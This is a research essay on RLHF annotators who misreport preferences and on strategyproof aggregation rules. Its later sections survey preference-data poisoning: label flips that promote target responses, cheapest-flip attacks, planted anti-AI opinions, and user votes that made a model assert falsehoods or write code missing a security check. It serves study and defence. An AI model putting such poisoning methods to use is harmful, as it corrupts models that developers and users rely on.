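Nobody seems to have documented paid annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. Research on their incentives has mostly addressed careless or unskilled work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes poor annotations to exhaustion and lack of expertise, and designs contracts that reward careful work. It also notes that a model's later performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's effort. This would also make it hard for a strategic annotator to tell whether a lie had worked.

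The closest evidence comes from experiments at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants who were told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals changed their behaviour to teach it to propose fair splits, whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI themselves. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports five such experiments, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each. An earlier paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reports that participants gave up rewards to teach an AI fairness.

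An annotator who misreports usually gives up nothing, so if people will pay to steer an AI, some would presumably do it for free. But the experimenters told participants exactly what their choices would teach and gave them a clear moral issue to care about, and annotators rarely have either. It is also unclear how deliberate the behaviour was. The university's account calls it intentional, whereas Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, say it is unknown whether people act on intuition and social norms or deliberately pursue their own gain.

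People also adjust their behaviour to influence recommendation systems. In an online experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants behaved differently when they believed this would get them better recommendations. Small changes in how the algorithm was described significantly changed their behaviour, and even older participants, who might be expected to be naive about algorithms, acted strategically. In a survey afterwards, some said they did this on their own music platforms to help the algorithm, and others to hide information from it. However, a listener gets the whole benefit of training their own recommendations, whereas an annotator shares control of one model with everyone else.

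Paid annotators may never use the model they help train, so a motive to misreport would have to come from somewhere else. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter that lists strategic annotation among the risks for RLHF, describes "nosy preferences" about what other people receive. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never help with a certain request, or should take a certain side in politics, has a reason to influence its answers to strangers. The participants who taught an AI to be fair without benefiting from it seem to have had such preferences.

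### What a large pool does to the incentive

In the pooled model from *Algorithmic Impact*, an annotator's gain from exaggerating equals their share of the labels multiplied by what they would gain if they supplied every label. With 10,000 equally active annotators, each gets a ten-thousandth of that full gain. Exaggerating still benefits the annotator, but a little extra effort or a small risk of losing the job would outweigh the benefit.

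One annotator can supply a larger share of the labels than the size of the workforce suggests. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early data, so each supplied around 4% on average. Shares can be even larger on particular subjects. If a developer has 10,000 annotators but only a dozen judge questions about one country's politics, each supplies on average about 8% of the labels that matter most for the model's answers on that subject.

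Burying, by contrast, works only if enough people lie to change which response comes first. Suppose 1,000 people share the colour preferences of the original five in the same proportions, so that 400 rank red first and 600 rank blue first. Honest answers give red 1,400 wins and blue 1,200. Each blue supporter who buries red takes one win from it, so blue takes the lead only if at least 201 of them lie. One liar has almost no effect, and so has little reason to lie unless they expect about 200 others to do the same. Organised groups can solve this problem by agreeing on their answers, and an attacker who controls many accounts can submit enough false answers alone.

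Pooling also hides who gave each label, so it is harder to spot an annotator whose answers look tactical. Recording identities would help, but it would also allow methods such as Pessimistic Social Welfare, which let one person outweigh the other ten in the example with eleven annotators.

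## Procedures that make honest answers worthwhile

Exaggerating helps an annotator when a more extreme report moves the result further. Suppose five people are deciding how much weight a chatbot should put on brevity. They want weights of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, and each prefers a result closer to their own. If the developer takes the mean, honest reports give 4.6, but the person who wants 8 can get exactly 8 by reporting 25. The person who wants 1 can then bring the mean down to 1 by reporting −34.

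If the developer takes the median, honest reports give 3. The person who wants 8 can't raise it, because any report above 3 leaves the median at 3 and any report below 3 lowers it. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin with showing that medians are strategyproof under certain conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas here someone who wants 8 always prefers 3 to 2.

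*Algorithmic Impact* uses a general test for such rules. A procedure is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. With the median, if the other four reports are 1, 2, 3 and 9, a person who wants 8 has a menu of every value from 2 to 3, and an honest report gets them 3, the closest value to 8. With the mean, the menu contains every number, including 8, but an honest report gets them 4.6.

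### A median of fitted rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which the observed choices are most probable.) They assume that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method works as follows:

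1. Collect a separate dataset of $n$ comparisons from each of $k$ annotators.
2. Fit a set of weights to each annotator's labels alone, using the usual logistic loss.
3. Around each fitted set, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind that annotator's labels. Its radius is roughly $\sqrt{(d + \log(k/\delta))/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an error. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested well and long in directions that they tested poorly.
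4. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible selection gives all the medians that the data allow.
5. Rate each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these medians gives it.
6. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

Taking a separate median for each feature can create a new reason to lie. Suppose a chatbot can give a short answer, with 1 unit of brevity and no thoroughness, or a long answer, with no brevity and 2 units of thoroughness:

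| | Weight on brevity | Weight on thoroughness | Value of short answer | Value of long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Georg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hana | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Median weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The median weights favour the long answer. Fatima likes thoroughness, but she prefers the short answer because it is brief. If she claims not to care about thoroughness, its median weight falls to 0 and she gets the short answer.

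Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within its range. A policy could then be both as brief and as thorough as possible, so Fatima would have no reason to lie. This assumption is strong because many qualities of a text compete.

Under this assumption, only the sign of each median weight matters, because the best policy raises a feature to its maximum if the median is positive and lowers it to its minimum if the median is negative. With an odd number of annotators, the rule is therefore a majority vote on whether more of each feature is good or bad. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof, because an annotator in the majority already has what they want and one in the minority can't change the result.

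Estimation error brings back a small incentive to misreport. Suppose a policy can set one feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and five annotators' true weights on it are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2. If each estimate could be off by 0.6, the median could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. Because its sign is uncertain, the cautious policy sets the feature to 0. If the middle annotator answers as if their weight were 0.7, the lowest possible median rises to 0.1 and the policy sets the feature to 1. That annotator gains 0.5, measured by their true weight.

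Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration can't reduce social welfare. It does no harm in this example, where the five weights add up to 0.5. But if the first annotator's weight were −4 instead of −2, the weights would add up to −1.5, and the same exaggeration would lower average utility by 0.3.

### What the guarantee requires

The gain from lying has an upper bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain at most

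$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator therefore roughly halves the possible gain. The coverage factor $\kappa_i$ is small when annotator $i$'s comparisons test every direction in which a policy could move. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training need good coverage only of the best policy, but an annotator who lies could push training toward any policy. Annotators can't change $\kappa_i$ through their answers, because it depends only on the pairs they receive.

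In practice the bound may be too loose to help. The constant $c$ grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible score. By the formula in the proof, raising that score from 1 to 5 makes the constant about 30 times larger, which would take almost 900 times as many comparisons to offset. The bound also grows with the number of features. One of the datasets in *Algorithmic Impact* has 15 features and an average of 57 comparisons per annotator, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is already about 0.5 before we include the other factors. A reward model that uses a language model's internal features to score responses may have thousands of them.

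The method also needs to know who gave each label, so it can't use pooled, anonymous data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average utility as well:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \underbrace{c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}}_{\text{median instead of mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The estimation term grows with the number of annotators. If a developer recruits ten times as many annotators, each must supply about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this term from growing, or a thousand times as many labels in total. This is an upper bound, so the true loss may be smaller.

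The term for using a median instead of a mean shrinks as more people join, because the proof assumes that the median of many people's weights approaches their mean. I think this step is wrong as the preprint states it. It holds when preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. In the earlier example, 21% of users prefer A by 3 units and 79% prefer B by 0.5. The median annotator prefers B however many people take part, so the method picks B and loses 0.235 units per person compared with choosing A. The method converges to the best policy only if the median and the mean have the same sign on every feature.

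The preprint reports no experiments, on either simulated or human labels.

### Voting on each choice

*Algorithmic Impact* avoids conflicts between features by having people vote on the responses themselves. In its model, a chatbot faces a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Write $\alpha_z$ for the difference between the two responses' features on query $z$, and $\theta$ for the weights in the chatbot's scores. The chatbot picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$. Compared with tossing a coin, a person with weights $\theta_n$ gains

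$$U_n(\theta) = \theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The vector $\psi(\theta)$ is the chatbot's impact, and it contains everything about the chatbot that affects anyone's welfare. The set of possible impacts, called impact space, is convex, so a single chatbot can match any mixture of two chatbots' impacts, or come arbitrarily close. A developer can therefore choose the welfare consequences first and then find the weights that produce them.

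In voting by query, each person's vote on query $z$ counts as +1 for the first response or −1 for the second. A function $f_z$ turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the chatbot picks the first response with probability $(1+f_z)/2$. The function can be any rule, such as a majority vote or an average, provided an extra vote for a response never lowers its chance of being picked and a unanimous vote decides the query.

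This procedure is strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, and on each query they control only their own vote. Voting for the response they like less can only hurt them, and exaggerating has no effect because the procedure counts only which response they prefer, not how strongly.

If Fatima, Georg and Hana vote between the two answers, Fatima has no reason to lie. But the short answer wins by two to one, even though it is worth only 5 to the three of them in total and the long one is worth 10, because Hana's strong preference counts as a single vote.

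Nobody can vote on every query a chatbot will receive, so a developer would have to infer the votes from each annotator's fitted weights. Fitting those weights again requires labels traceable to individual annotators. *Algorithmic Impact* assumes that the reported weights are known, so its guarantee doesn't account for errors in fitting them.

If $f_z$ is the average of the votes, a 70–30 split makes the chatbot pick the more popular response 70% of the time. On average, this is the same as choosing an annotator at random for each query and following their preference, a rule called random dictatorship. The developer may make some annotators more likely to be chosen than others, as long as these chances don't depend on what anyone reports. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a single set of weights can give every person the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely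 as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train one model per annotator and switch between them.

### When pooled training is strategyproof

Ordinary reward-model training, which pools everyone's labels, turns out to be closely related to random dictatorship. Write $\mu_z$ for the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first response. At the lowest loss, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

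$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta))\,\alpha_z\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

The right-hand side is the impact of a chatbot that answers each query by drawing one of the labels at random. If annotators answer without noise, each label is a vote, and pooled training becomes a form of voting by query. If each annotator also supplies the same share of labels on every query, pooled training becomes a random dictatorship.

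This result and the finding that annotators can manipulate the Borda ranking follow from the same equation, though they seem to contradict each other. When each response has its own feature, the equation reduces to matching average win rates, which puts the scores in Borda order. The scores are identical in the two cases, but the policy uses them differently.

Carla and Dario's lie about red and green backfires if the policy chooses between two random colours with the probabilities that the scores imply. Suppose instead that the policy always picks the higher-scoring of the two. Honest labels rank the colours red, blue, green, so the policy picks red over blue. The lie changes the ranking to blue, red, green, so the policy picks blue over red, and its other two choices stay the same. Carla and Dario gain without losing anything. Offering the policy only two responses at a time therefore doesn't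 remove the incentive to lie. The policy must also choose between them with the implied probabilities.

The other conditions of the pooled model still apply, and the labels must be nearly free of noise. The bound on the remaining difference between pooled training and random dictatorship depends on each annotator's weakest preference. An annotator whose utility gap is never below 3 contributes a factor of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, but a single query with a gap of 0.5 raises that factor to 0.61.

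Laboratories often break the condition on probabilities by using a KL coefficient below 1 (Anthropic's was 0.001), which makes the policy favour high scores more strongly than the implied probabilities do. This makes RLHF in practice closer to the version that people can manipulate.

### What random dictatorship would cost

In the four datasets from *Algorithmic Impact*, a random dictatorship would lose between 16% and 42% of the best achievable average welfare, according to weights fitted to each participant's choices:

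| Choices about | Features | Accuracy on unseen choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the majority's share minus the minority's, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80–20 split. Four datasets are too few to show that narrower majorities generally mean larger losses.

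The trolley figure is the least trustworthy. In a check on 200 participants, the fitted preferences had an average logistic loss of 1.005 on unseen choices, worse than the 0.693 a model would get by predicting 50% every time. The fits for language model responses were better, with a loss of 0.512. Adding squared features to allow for nonlinear preferences clearly improved predictions only in the kidney data, where it hardly changed the welfare results.

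Replacing ordinary RLHF doesn't necessarily cause these losses. By the equivalence above, pooled training on noise-free labels from equally active annotators would lose just as much if the policy used the implied probabilities. Much of the loss may come from following the minority some of the time. For example, if everyone cares equally and every query splits 80–20, random dictatorship loses 40% of the achievable welfare. A majority vote on each query would lose nothing in this case and is also strategyproof, but the experiments didn't include it.

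*Algorithmic Impact* also tests a rule that maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. On the language model data, ordinary RLHF, random dictatorship and plain welfare maximisation all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would. The minimum prevented this but reduced average welfare. But because the rule gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, annotators have a reason to appear worse off than they are, as they do under max-min rules.

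Participants in these experiments had no chance to misreport, so the experiments measure the drawbacks of honesty-inducing rules but not the benefits. An August 2026 version of *Algorithmic Impact* says that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, though it expects the problem to grow as algorithms make more consequential decisions.

### Charging for influence

A developer can also keep the rule that maximises total utility and charge people for the effect of their reports. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, payment schemes for RLHF often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss that their participation causes everyone else. If $\hat J_j(\pi)$ is person $j$'s reported utility from a policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy chosen using all the reports, person $i$ pays

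$$p_i = \max_{\pi}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat J_j(\pi) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\hat J_j(\hat\pi).$$

This removes the incentive to exaggerate in the earlier example with two annotators, where lying changed the outcome from response a to response b:

| First annotator's report | Outcome | Utility | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerated | b | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

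The second annotator would have chosen a on their own, which is worth 0.5 to them, while b is worth nothing. The liar must pay that 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 they gain from the switch to b. In general, the charge makes each person's net benefit equal to the total utility minus an amount they can't influence. Honest reporting is best for them because it leads the developer to maximise that total.

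The scheme works less well for paid annotators. When both report honestly, the second annotator changes the outcome from b to a and so owes 0.25. An annotator who did the job properly would lose part of their wage for disagreeing with a colleague. The developer also needs each person's utilities in units of money, but pairwise labels give only noisy information about preferences. To calculate the charges exactly, the developer has to find the best policy for the whole group and then again without each person in turn, which makes 1,001 policies for 1,000 annotators. The guarantee weakens if training doesn't find the best policy.

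Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical" in real applications. They cite three 2024 papers that design payment rules. Park and colleagues address feedback from people with different preferences, Sun and colleagues address fine-tuning with multiple reward models, and Soumalias and colleagues include an application to online advertising. Advertising looks better suited to payments, since advertisers already pay for influence and can put a price on it. But a scheme that makes advertisers report honestly still favours those who can pay most, and users' interests count only if someone reports them.

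### Paying in influence

In another 2024 paper that Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss, Hao and Duan reward annotators with future influence instead of money. Annotators give feedback in successive rounds, and the developer combines it in a weighted average. Over time, the method identifies the most accurate annotator and adjusts the weights to encourage honest reports. If, for example, each inaccurate report cut an annotator's weight by 20%, ten such reports would leave them with about 11% of their original influence.

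The threat of a lower weight does not deter an annotator who never expects to return. The developer also needs a way to measure accuracy, which is easier for medication dosages than for political controversies. Where people sincerely want different things, a dissenter could lose influence for answering honestly, much as reliability weighting can penalise a minority.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also question Hao and Duan's assumption that annotators try to influence the estimated rewards, since people usually care about what the trained model does. Carla and Dario said that green was better than red only because it made blue win, and if training happens only once, losing influence afterwards would not harm them.

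## Corrupted labels and user votes

Strategyproof procedures stop people from gaining by misreporting their own preferences, but they don't stop an attacker from altering other people's labels, opening a hundred accounts or publishing a tainted dataset for developers to download. How much such an attacker can achieve depends partly on their access.

An attacker who can flip labels reverses recorded choices, perhaps by bribing annotators or infecting their computers with malware, but can't change the prompts or responses. An attacker who can add comparisons writes the prompt, both responses and the label. An ordinary chatbot user writes prompts and votes on replies that the model wrote.

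Flipping a label changes the margin twice as much as adding one, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. For the 100 annotators who split 73–27 between A and B, flipping 23 of the labels for A produces a tie, while an attacker who can only add comparisons needs 46 new labels for B. With 1,000 honest labels split the same way, both attacks need ten times as many labels. But an attacker who adds comparisons can pick a subject that the honest data barely cover, where there are almost no honest labels to offset the new ones.

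### Promoting one response

Flipping 0.3% of the training labels can move a reward model's lowest-scored response to the top. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on about 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. They then flipped labels to raise the score of the response the model had scored lowest. After about 90 flips, the retrained model scored that response at least as high as every response they compared it with. Moving the highest-scored response to the bottom took equally few flips.

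The figure is accurate, but it comes from a single training run on one dataset, and the researchers trace it to the structure of that dataset. The same responses turn up in many comparisons, so the attacker can concentrate the flips on the target and others like it. Ninety labels are a tiny share of the data but may be a large share of the labels that affect the target's score. In other settings the same kind of attack needed more:

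| What the reward model scored | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |
| A simulated hopping robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |

The success rate here is the share of other outcomes that the target matches or beats. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons fell only slightly, so a developer who checks only that accuracy would probably miss the attack.

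Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained policies on the corrupted chatbot scores, this time with a randomly chosen target. Without an attack, the policy chose the target response less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, and 99% of the time when 5% were flipped.

### The cheapest set of flips

These results show that particular attacks worked, but not whether they needed as many flips as they used. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculated the minimum number needed for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For comparison $i$, $\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses, and $w_i$ is 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. As in the earlier equation for pooled training, the labels affect the fitted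 weights only through a sum, here $\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

An attacker can use this to flip fewer labels. Suppose there is one feature, and in four comparisons the first response has more of it, by 1, 1, 1 and 3 units. All four labels favour the first response. Flipping the three labels on the small differences cuts the sum from 6 to 3, which makes the fitted weight 0. Flipping only the label on the large difference has the same effect.

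Finding the cheapest attack is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Write $\delta$ for the list of label changes in some existing attack, and $P\delta$ for the part of that list that affects the fitted weights. Any attack that produces the same reward model must then change at least

$$\frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\|P\delta\|_\infty}$$

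labels, which is the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$ divided by its largest entry. In the example, the three-flip attack gives $P\delta = (-0.25, -0.25, -0.25, -0.75)$. The squares add up to 0.75 and the largest entry is 0.75, so the minimum is exactly one flip.

The reduction in label changes is largest when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different label changes then have the same effect. If the features stay fixed, adding comparisons never reduces the number of label changes needed to reach a given target.

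For a practical test, the researchers started from an earlier attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model write longer responses. They then looked for an equivalent attack that needed fewer flips, and trained models on the altered data with DPO. The new attack used 20% to 30% fewer flips on Anthropic's 2022 data and 8% to 13% fewer on a smaller safety dataset. It did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features.

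Some of this saving made the attack weaker. On Anthropic's data, the original attack made one small model's responses 55% longer, while the more efficient version made them only 27% longer. In theory, both versions produce the same reward model, but this result assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously, that training finds the exact optimum and that the features don't change. None of these assumptions holds in full training of a language model.

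### Certificates that rule attacks out

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives conditions under which no choice of $K$ label flips can take training to a particular target. The paper covers DPO for policies that are linear in fixed features, and the same approach extends to linear reward models.

Their proof starts from the slope of the logistic loss. Flipping a label changes the observed preference in that slope but not the predicted one, so it shifts the slope by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the current weights. Training settles where the total slope is zero, so to make it settle at the attacker's weights, the flips must together cancel the clean data's slope at those weights, $g^\dagger$.

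Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift that a single flip can cause, and let $\mu$ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No set of $K$ flips can bring the remaining slope within $\varepsilon$ of zero if

$$\big(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose $\|g^\dagger\| = 10$, $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. The certificate then rules out attacks of these sizes:

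| Similarity $\mu$ | Largest attack ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 flips |
| 0.2 | 20 flips |
| 1 | 9 flips |

The effects of flips add up fully only when they push in the same direction. Because $\mu$ depends on the most similar pair in the dataset, a single pair of near-identical comparisons brings it close to 1. This certificate would therefore be of little use for a dataset full of repeated responses, like the one in the 0.3% result. Yang and colleagues also offer a version based on all the shifts together.

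Both certificates cover one target at a time, so ruling out one harmful policy rules out only policies very close to it. An attacker may accept any of thousands of others. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist. The experiments also don't show how many flipped labels it would take to cause real harm, because the researchers planted each attack themselves. In one test, they flipped 7 of 50 labels from a real preference dataset, calculated the resulting target, and checked that their methods could find the same 7 flips.

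### Whether a bigger dataset is safer

The same argument gives a minimum number of flips proportional to $\|g^\dagger\|$. This slope is a sum over the comparisons, so collecting twice as much data of the same kind roughly doubles both the slope and the minimum. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues proved a similar result in 2025 for attackers who add comparisons. The number they must add to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

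A large dataset protects the subjects that honest annotators judged, but an attacker who can add comparisons chooses which subject to target. In the 73–27 example, another 100 honest labels on A and B, split in the same proportion, would raise the number of labels the attacker must add from 46 to 92. A million comparisons about cooking would leave that number at 46, at least when scores are independent.

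### When the preference is learned but the behaviour is not

We might expect poisoning 10% of the data to be more than enough to manipulate a model on a subject where no other data contradicts the poisoned examples. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, as part of a study of datasets that raise a model's benchmark score while planting a hidden behaviour. They trained two language models with DPO on preference pairs after poisoning 10% of them. In each poisoned pair, the prompt was about AI, and the preferred response took a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for.

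| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the poisoned response, before training | 6.5% of pairs | 1.3% of pairs |
| Favours the poisoned response, after training | 98.7% of pairs | 99.6% of pairs |
| Attacks AI on new prompts, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Attacks AI on new prompts, after training | 30% | 7% |

The models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, but their own responses mostly didn't reflect it. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest this is because DPO trains a model on how two responses compare, not on how likely it is to write either one. If a model has a one in a million chance of writing the poisoned response and a one in ten million chance of writing the other response in the pair, it ranks the pair as the attacker wants but will almost never write the poisoned response. When the researchers trained models to imitate poisoned answers directly, the planted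 behaviours appeared in 82% to 100% of tests, with only 2% to 10% of the data poisoned.

Each model was trained only once, so the gap between 30% and 7% may partly reflect chance. The experiment also used DPO, which has no separate reward model. A policy trained against a reward model writes its own responses and gets a score for each, so it might find and reinforce the poisoned behaviour more readily than one trained with DPO, but the experiment didn't test this.

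Comparing the attacks side by side helps to explain why a 0.3% attack can succeed completely while a 10% attack mostly fails:

| Attack | Share corrupted | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Wang and colleagues, reward model | 0.3% of labels | The target response outscores others | 100% |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues, policy | 1–5% of labels | The policy chooses the target response | 93–99% |
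| Earlier length attack, as run by Kusaka and colleagues | 5% of labels | Responses get longer | 25–163% longer |
| Wu, Hong and colleagues, policy | 10% of pairs | An unrequested opinion appears on new prompts | 7–30% |

Changing the score of one known response is the easiest of these goals, because the attacker knows which comparisons matter and the change doesn't have to generalise. Making responses longer is a broad change, but every language model can already write at length, so the attack only has to make it do so more often. Unrequested opinions have to carry over to unseen prompts, and the policy rarely wrote them before the attack. Because the success rates measure different things, they don't support a general rule that a certain percentage of corrupted labels is safe.

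### What one user can do with prompts and votes

Chatbot users have the weakest access, since they can't write the responses they vote on. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that even this access may be enough to change a model's behaviour for all its users.

A vote can only reinforce what the model has already written. The simulated attacker therefore used prompts that led the model to state a chosen falsehood some of the time, then voted the false replies up and the true ones down. Two small open models complied in 47% and 68% of trials. GPT-5 complied in 43%, so the first step also works on a much stronger model, though the researchers did not then train it.

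The researchers mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small model, on the mixture using KTO, a method that learns from votes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. Then they questioned the trained model without the attacker's prompts.

When asked to choose between two statements about an animal that doesn't exist, the model picked the false one 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate was 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question. For false financial news, such as a stock market crash that never happened, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed almost the same, so routine testing would not have revealed the change.

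Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would usually be in conversation. When the researchers asked open questions, the model returned to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when up to 2,000 of the 5,000 votes were poisoned. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 votes were poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.

The exception was insecure code, where the attacker voted for programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website. After the same 200 votes, the model left out the check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. The researchers suggest that votes can more easily promote something a model already knows how to do than teach it a new fact. The insecure code result is the most worrying because the programs still work and the user may never look for the missing check.

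The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes did little to cancel the attack because they were about other topics. That would explain the apparent conflict with the proof that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset.

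Unlike in this simulation, some of a real service's honest users would vote on the same subject. The service would probably also collect far more than 100 ordinary votes for every poisoned one, the highest ratio tested, and it might discard suspicious votes before training. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems.

The reported effect was clearly much weaker with DPO on the same data, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the paper calls this comparable to the main result. No experiment put a separate reward model between the votes and the policy, as OpenAI appears to have done when it added a reward based on users' votes to GPT-4o's training. The attack shows that votes can plant specific behaviour in a small model trained directly on them, but the number of votes needed to do so in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

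### Why developers still want users' feedback

Ignoring user feedback would remove this risk, but users notice mistakes that other checks miss. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on untrue responses, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor.

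More direct evidence comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They looked at what people write when a chatbot gets something wrong, such as a correction in the next message. To measure its value, they took good responses to 500 hard prompts and planted errors in them. They then asked language models to improve the flawed responses, with or without feedback about the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations with real feedback:

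| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers next selected the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which version was better. When the errors were planted, it chose the corrected response 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. In the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. In the remaining cases, it declared a tie or chose the wrong response.

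The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. With planted errors, the automatic check of whether a response had fixed the problem agreed closely with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In the real conversations, agreement was weak, at 0.24, so the check may have been wrong in some of the cases where the judge appeared to be mistaken.

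Developers can also learn much more from a written correction than from a vote, because a thumbs-down doesn't show whether a reply was false, rude or too long. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourage quick individual verdicts on performance and discourage discussion among users. They analyzed the 2023 interface, but the basic limitation applies to any pair of buttons.

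Useful feedback can also be personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort the real feedback, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has made a reasonable request, but a developer shouldn't train the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

### Defences and their costs

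A common first defence is to find and delete suspicious data. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried one filter that removes comparisons with unusual internal representations and another that removes those the reward model fits worst. In the chatbot experiment, neither had a significant effect on the 0.3% attack. The first filter detects little because the flipped labels are attached to ordinary prompts and responses.

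Removing poorly fitted labels also removes honest disagreement. When 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward model has a loss of 0.31 on each label for A and 1.31 on each label for B. A filter that deletes the worst-fitted labels would start with the 27 labels for B, and the reward model would then be trained as if everyone preferred A.

Models may even fit the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. Wu, Hong and colleagues found this when they trained models to imitate poisoned answers, and a filter for high losses caught almost none of the poisoned examples. The models presumably fit these examples better because they all shared the same simple pattern. A filter for unusually low losses might work better, but it would also flag clean examples that are easy to fit.

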